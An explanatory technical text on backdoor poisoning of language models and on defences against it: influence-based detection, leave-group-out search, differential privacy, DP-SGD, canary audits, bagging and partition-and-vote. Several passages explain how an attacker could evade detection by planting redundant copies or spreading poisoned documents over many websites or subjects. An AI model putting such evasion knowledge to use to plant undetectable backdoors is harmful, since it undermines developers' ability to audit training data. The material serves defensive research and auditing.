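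### When 250 documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute on how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to create a backdoor. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant, although the amount of clean data grew more than fortyfold. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Anthropic puts the number at 250 and limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

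A constant number means that the poisoned share shrinks as datasets grow. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* gives it as 0.00016% of the data, or one part in 625,000. Such a low share makes precision much harder to achieve. If a fraction $\pi$ of the examples is poisoned, and a method flags a fraction $R$ of the poisoned examples and a fraction $F$ of the clean ones, then

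$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

The next table applies this formula to three of the results above. For the insecure code, we assume normally distributed scores with equal spread and a threshold that 1% of secure examples exceed.

| Result | Poison flagged, $R$ | Clean data flagged, $F$ | Precision in the original test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | Precision at 1 in 625,000 |
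|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-INE, Biden instructions | 60% | 18% | 14% | 0.3% | 0.0005% |
| Gradients, insecure code (Mistral) | 22% | 1% | 96% | 2% | 0.004% |
| RepT, backdoor (Llama-3-8B) | 99.9% | 0.005% | 99.9% | 95% | 3% |

If one document in 625,000 is poisoned, an auditor reading f-INE's top 20% would have to read about 190,000 documents for each poisoned one they found. With RepT's error rates, they would read about 34, so finding all 250 poisoned documents would mean reading about 8,500, which is feasible. But Li and colleagues measured RepT's false-alarm rate on only 4,750 clean examples, and a web-scale dataset contains far more varied text, including harmless documents that resemble the query.

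Planting many documents also makes each one hard to detect by removing it alone. Suppose the 250 documents together raise the probability of the unwanted behaviour from 0 to 1, and each contributes equally. Removing one then lowers the probability by 0.004. If the standard deviation across training seeds is 0.1, detecting this change at four standard errors takes 20,000 training runs with the document and 20,000 without it. Removing all 250 lowers the probability from 1 to 0, which is obvious from one run with them and one without.

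If the attacker plants more documents than the attack needs, the effect of removing any one of them can fall to zero, as with two copies of the same example. A more accurate estimate of the leave-one-out effect would not help find them, but the gradient-similarity scores of f-INE and LESS can still be high because they don't measure that effect.

The effect of poisoned examples can also depend on clean ones. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to create a backdoor by itself, yet create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. If every example contains the trigger, the training data don't establish whether the unusual response depends on the trigger or on something else about the task. The clean examples settle this by showing the normal response when the trigger is absent.

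An auditor who tested a suspicious file by fine-tuning a model on that file alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it was harmless. Clean examples can also have large leave-one-out effects on the backdoor, since the backdoor may not form without them. A high score then shows that the behaviour depends on an example, but does not show that an attacker planted it.

### Removing examples in groups

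The natural response to coordinated poison is to measure the effect of removing a whole group. For a group $G$, this *leave-group-out effect* is

$$\Delta_G = \mathbb{E}_r[f(S, r)] - \mathbb{E}_r[f(S^{\setminus G}, r)],$$

where $S^{\setminus G}$ is the dataset without the group. An ordinary influence function estimates $\Delta_G$ by adding up the estimated effects of the group's members. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that such a sum can't capture interactions within the group, and develops an approximation that includes them. Rescaled influence functions have the same limitation. The definition behind f-INE applies to groups without modification, because the guessing game can compare models trained with and without any set of examples.

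All these methods need a candidate group, and there are far too many possible groups to test them all. The auditor can narrow the choice by grouping examples that share a trait, such as source, author or subject.

*Concept Influence* (2026) groups training data by meaning, using a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. In one demonstration, a model fine-tuned on a mixture of normal and malicious data produced a response about violent revenge. The groups that most influenced this response concerned subjects such as slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and most of their influence came from the malicious data. These groups give the auditor a more useful explanation than a list of single documents. But the demonstration covers only one query and does not measure a detection rate, and an attacker could spread planted documents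 over many subjects.

Grouping documents by source makes the search by retraining faster. Suppose an auditor has observed the unwanted behaviour and believes that one of 1,000 websites supplied all the planted documents. They can train a model on half of the websites and check whether it shows the behaviour. If it does, the source is in that half; otherwise, it is in the other half. Repeating this with the remaining suspects identifies the website in about ten training runs.

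The near-constant number of poisoned documents helps the auditor, because it suggests that a much smaller model would learn the same simple backdoor. However, the auditor can't also save computation by sampling the training documents at random. A random sample of 6 billion of the 260 billion tokens would contain only about six of the 250 planted documents, probably too few to create the backdoor.

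The search can also go wrong if the backdoor depends on clean examples from other websites. A model trained on the half with the planted documents might then behave normally, and the auditor would continue with the wrong half. If the attacker has spread the documents over many websites, each half contains about 125 of them, so either both models show the behaviour or neither does, and the auditor learns nothing about where the documents came from.

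## Can anyone guarantee that no example has a large effect?

An auditor who estimates the effects of a million training examples and finds none above 0.1 may still have missed a larger one. Some estimates may be wrong, and the auditor may have measured the wrong queries, since only the attacker knows which phrase triggers a backdoor. A guarantee has to cover every example and every query. Developers can get one by changing the learner so that no example can have a large effect.

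### Differential privacy

The best-known guarantee of this kind is *differential privacy*, whose standard definition appears in the work of Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*. Take any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ by the addition or removal of one example. A learner is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $E$ of possible trained models,

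$$\Pr[A(S) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S') \in E] + \delta.$$

The probabilities are over the learner's own randomness. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the guarantee stronger, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

With $\delta = 0$, this definition limits the memorisation score. Let $a$ be the probability that the model labels an example correctly after training on it, and $b$ the probability without it. Applying the definition to correct answers gives $a \le e^\varepsilon b$, and applying it to wrong answers gives $1 - b \le e^\varepsilon(1 - a)$. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

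$$a - b \le \frac{e^\varepsilon - 1}{e^\varepsilon + 1}.$$

No memorisation score can exceed 0.05 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 0.46 for $\varepsilon = 1$, or 0.96 for $\varepsilon = 4$. A positive $\delta$ raises each limit by less than $\delta$.

The same limit applies to the leave-one-out effect on any measurement between 0 and 1, at any query. This includes inputs with a trigger, which the averages in stability theory can miss.

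For unlikely outputs, the inequality $a \le e^\varepsilon b$ is much stricter. Suppose models trained without a passage have, averaged over seeds, a one-in-a-million chance of completing it with a certain phone number. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, training on the passage can raise that average to at most 2.7 in a million.

The guarantee compares distributions of models, so it doesn't limit the effect of an example at a fixed seed. A deterministic learner can't satisfy the definition with $\delta = 0$ unless it ignores its data.

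### Clipping and noise

Developers usually obtain the guarantee with *DP-SGD*, a modified version of ordinary gradient training. Each step works as follows:

1. Choose a random batch by including each example independently with a small probability.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each example separately.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed length $c$ to that length.
4. Add up the gradients, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma c$ in every direction, and update the model.

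Clipping limits how much one example can change the model in a step, and the noise hides a change of that size. The random batches help too, because an observer doesn't know which steps used the example.

The noise also hides some of what the developer wants the model to learn. Larger batches reduce this problem because they spread the same amount of noise over more examples, but they take more computation. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models the trade-off between computation, privacy and performance.

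Google used a version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), it was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch. The privacy guarantee for each sequence is $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$.

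The table compares VaultGemma's benchmark scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's team puts the gap at roughly five years of progress. Some of that gap may come from Gemma 3's newer architecture and training recipe rather than from privacy. Many facts appear in only a few documents, so the large drop on TriviaQA fits Feldman's argument that learners need to memorise rare examples.

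The team also prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and compared its output with the next 50 tokens of the passage. They found no memorised passages, even allowing for small differences. Every earlier Gemma model had memorised a detectable share.

An $\varepsilon$ of 2 by itself would permit a memorisation score of 0.76, but the training settings imply a much lower limit. If the 13 trillion training tokens fill about 12.7 billion sequences, each sequence is used in about four of the 100,000 steps. A formula given by Steinke and colleagues for DP-SGD then limits the best possible membership test to about 51.2% accuracy when half the candidates are members, which corresponds to a memorisation score of at most about 0.023. The stated $\varepsilon$ gives a much weaker limit because it also has to cover very rare outcomes, down to probabilities near $\delta$.

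### Groups of examples

The guarantee weakens quickly for groups. Removing $k$ examples one at a time applies the definition $k$ times, so with $\delta = 0$ the group's guarantee is $k\varepsilon$. The largest possible effect of the whole group is then

$$\frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{k\varepsilon} + 1}.$$

| Examples in the group | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
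|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | over 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.46 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 250 | 0.85 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

To limit the effect of 250 planted documents to 0.46, a developer would need an $\varepsilon$ of 0.004 per document. Weaker guarantees can't rule out such an attack, although clipping and noise may still disrupt it.

Repeated text causes the same problem without an attacker. VaultGemma's training data contains some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence separately. For seven copies, $k\varepsilon$ is 14, which permits almost any effect. The limit of 0.023 is more useful, because it limits the total effect of seven removals to at most 0.16. A long document also fills several sequences, so its author gets a weaker guarantee than the stated one.

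### Planting test examples in one training run

The proof behind differential privacy gives an upper limit on $\varepsilon$. A *privacy audit* gives a lower limit by showing how much an observer can actually learn. Earlier audits trained hundreds of models with and without a chosen example. Steinke and colleagues need only one run, because they test many examples at once:

1. Choose $m$ test examples, known as *canaries*, and toss a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it.
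2. Train one model on the included canaries and all the ordinary data.
3. Give each canary a score that should be higher if the model trained on it, for example one based on its loss.
4. Guess that the canaries with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were not. Make no guess about the rest.

If the learner is differentially private with $\delta = 0$, each guess is right with probability at most $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon + 1)$, which is 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$. Steinke and colleagues prove that the total number of correct guesses is no more likely to be large than if each guess were independently right with this probability. The proof relies on each canary being included independently. Treating the canaries as one group of $m$ examples would give a far weaker result.

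Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 guesses and gets 800 right. A learner with $\varepsilon = 1$ would produce more than about 754 correct guesses only 5% of the time, so the auditor can reject that value. At the same confidence level, the auditor can reject values up to about 1.25.

For an image classifier trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, the audit gave $\varepsilon \ge 1.8$ and the proof gave $\varepsilon \le 4$, so the true value could lie anywhere between these limits. The auditor could see the model's weights throughout training, and the canaries reduced accuracy by less than 5%. If an audit's lower limit exceeds the proven upper limit, the proof or the code probably contains a mistake.

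Researchers have since tried to get more information from a single run. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a 2024 variant that gave better estimates, in which the auditor guesses which canary from each set the developer used. It also studies the harder case in which the auditor can only insert examples and observe the final model. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines how much an auditor can learn from one run, and *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) examines whether an audit can do without a training run of its own.

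These audits don't score the ordinary training data, because the developer always includes it and there are no excluded examples to compare it with. Canaries are often unusual texts or images that are easy to recognise, so a high result may reveal little about typical examples. A low result doesn't prove safety, because a better scoring method or different canaries might have produced a higher one.

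### Bagging

Bagging, which averages the predictions of models trained on random subsets of the data, provides a different guarantee without adding noise to the gradients. It works for any learner with bounded outputs, including one that depends on the order of its data. We assume that each subset includes each example independently with probability $p$, that predictions lie between 0 and 1, and that there are enough models for their average to have converged.

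As before, let $m_i$ be the average effect of example $i$ across random subsets. Removing the example from the dataset changes the bagged prediction by $p\,m_i$, because only a fraction $p$ of the models trained on it. The variance of a prediction between 0 and 1 is at most ¼, so the lower bound for random subsets gives $\sum_i p(1-p)\,m_i^2 \le ¼$. Multiplying by $p/(1-p)$ gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \Delta_i^2 \le \frac{p}{4(1-p)},$$

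where $\Delta_i$ is the leave-one-out effect on the bagged prediction at any one query. This is the guarantee of Soloff and colleagues for independent inclusion. They also prove that each individual effect is at most $p$. The number of examples with an effect of at least $\tau$ is therefore at most $p/(4(1-p)\tau^2)$, and zero if $\tau > p$.

| Share of data in each subset, $p$ | Largest possible effect | Limit on the sum of squares | Most examples with an effect of at least 0.05 |
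|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.25 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0 |

These limits don't depend on the size of the dataset. With 50,000 examples and $p = 0.5$, at most 0.2% of them can change a given prediction by 0.05 or more.

The limit on the sum of squares holds for every dataset, so it also limits the Efron–Stein sum. If the examples are independent, the variance of the bagged prediction across datasets is therefore at most $p/(4(1-p))$. For $p = 0.5$ this bound is 0.25, which adds no information because the variance of any random quantity between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25. For $p = 0.1$ it limits the standard deviation to 0.17.

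Soloff and colleagues show that the theorem is nearly the best possible. When subsets have a fixed size, the average-case guarantee fails for some learners if we tighten the limit by a factor of slightly more than $\pi$. They also simulated a nearly unregularised logistic regression with 500 examples and 200 features. Removing a single example often changed its predictions substantially, but the bagged version satisfied the guarantee.

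Even with bagging, every training example can have a large self-effect, up to $p$ in the earlier example of a memorising learner. To keep all self-effects below 0.05, the developer has to train each model on less than 5% of the data, which may make the models much less accurate.

Bagging also needs many models. With 10,000 of them, the theorem for a finite number of models adds about 0.035 to the guaranteed limit on effect size, if we allow an extra 1% of examples to exceed that limit. Soloff and colleagues note that reducing this added term to the size of the typical effects would take about as many models as there are examples, which is usually unrealistic.

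For outputs without a fixed range, one suggestion is to clip each model's prediction to the range of the training labels. A planted label of 1008 would stretch that range, so a developer can ignore a few of the highest and lowest labels when setting the range.

For a group of $k$ examples, the largest possible effect is $1 - (1-p)^k$, the share of subsets that contain at least one of them. With $p = 0.001$, removing 250 planted documents can change the average prediction by at most 0.22. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the average-case guarantee to the removal of several examples.

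### Splitting the data and voting

In a *partition-and-vote* defence, the developer divides the dataset into $K$ non-overlapping parts, trains one model on each with a fixed seed, and returns the answer that gets the most votes. The developer must assign each example to a part based only on its content, for instance with a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed but random-looking number. Adding or removing an example then changes only one model and at most one vote.

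Suppose 1,000 models vote, with 800 for "safe" and 200 for "unsafe". Each planted example can move at most one vote from "safe" to "unsafe", which reduces the lead of 600 by two. An attacker therefore needs at least 300 planted examples to produce a tie, whatever those examples contain and whatever the attacker knows about the defence. If the vote had been 600 to 400, 100 planted examples might have been enough.

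The developer can calculate this margin for any query without knowing whether any examples are poisoned. Exact copies of a text all go to the same part, so together they can change only one vote. Altered copies usually go to different parts, so they can change several.

The calculation assumes that one planted example is enough to control a model fully. But 250 documents spread over 1,000 parts would leave most parts with none or one, which is probably too few to create a backdoor. The real protection may therefore be much stronger than the guarantee.

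Training all $K$ models takes about as much computation as training one model on the whole dataset, if training time is proportional to the amount of data. But each model learns from only $1/K$ of the data. Splitting a dataset of 260 billion tokens into 1,000 parts leaves 260 million per model, which is very little for a language model. Answering a query also requires running 1,000 models instead of one.

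### What a black-box test cannot certify

Developers may prefer to keep their existing learner and test whether it is stable. Kim and Barber studied how well such a test can work when the auditor can run the learner on any data but can't read its code. They call a learner stable if removing one random training example changes the prediction at a new query by more than $\tau$ with probability at most $\eta$. They require that the test wrongly certify an unstable learner with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the learner and the data distribution.

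Suppose the auditor has $N$ labelled examples and wants to certify the learner for training sets of size $n$. Even if the learner is perfectly stable, the probability that the test certifies it is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\eta)^{N/n}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\eta = 0.1$ and only enough data for one training set, the limit is 5.6%, barely better than issuing certificates at random. It rises to 14% with ten times as much data and reaches 100% only with about 29 times as much. For $\eta = 0.001$, the auditor would need about 3,000 times as much data as one training set to raise the limit to 100%, or 150 million examples for a learner that trains on 50,000. Even then, the certificate would allow a large effect in one case out of a thousand.

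The proof hides a flaw in a stable learner. It changes the learner to return a corrupted model whenever the training data contains one particular value, and changes the data source to produce that value occasionally. The new learner is unstable, but an auditor with little data will probably never see the value, and so can't distinguish the new learner from the old one. A test that often certified the old learner would therefore certify the new one too often.

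More computation doesn't solve this problem. Kim and Barber show that for some sample sizes, the best possible test trains the learner twice on each independent batch of data, once with and once without one example. Inspecting the trained models barely helps the auditor, even if every model is known to be linear, because the flaw is in the training procedure.

Their theorem assumes that the inputs or labels can take infinitely many values. Luo and Barber extend it to finite data and limited computation. If the auditor can train on at most $B$ examples in total, counting repeats, $B/n$ replaces $N/n$ in the formula. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, five full-size training runs give at most an 8.5% chance of certifying a stable learner, however much data is available. In this setting, the flaw can lie in random seeds that the auditor never tries.

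In principle, an auditor with little data but enough computation could try every possible input and label. This might work for a few yes-or-no survey questions, but there are far too many possible small colour images or passages of text to try them all.

Both papers assume a symmetric learner and independent examples from one source. They also require the test to be valid for every learner and every source, so an auditor who can justify further assumptions may do better. The theorems don't prevent an auditor from discovering instability, since a few large changes can be enough to show it. They also don't apply to the effects of removing examples from one actual dataset, which an auditor can measure by retraining. Kim and Barber suggest that a version of stability that treats the observed data as fixed may be easier to test, but they leave the question open.

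An auditor with access to the training procedure can prove a limit instead of inferring it from examples. Researchers have proved stability for nearest-neighbour rules and ridge regression in this way. The proofs for DP-SGD and bagging also rely on known steps, although the learner being bagged can remain a black box. Luo and Barber suggest studying learners that are only partly known, such as a complicated network that produces features for a simple regression. A guarantee for the regression alone would not cover an example's effect on the features.

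The auditor also has to confirm that the developer followed the procedure. For DP-SGD, this means checking the clipping, the noise and how the code selected each batch. The auditor can't verify any of these from the final model alone.
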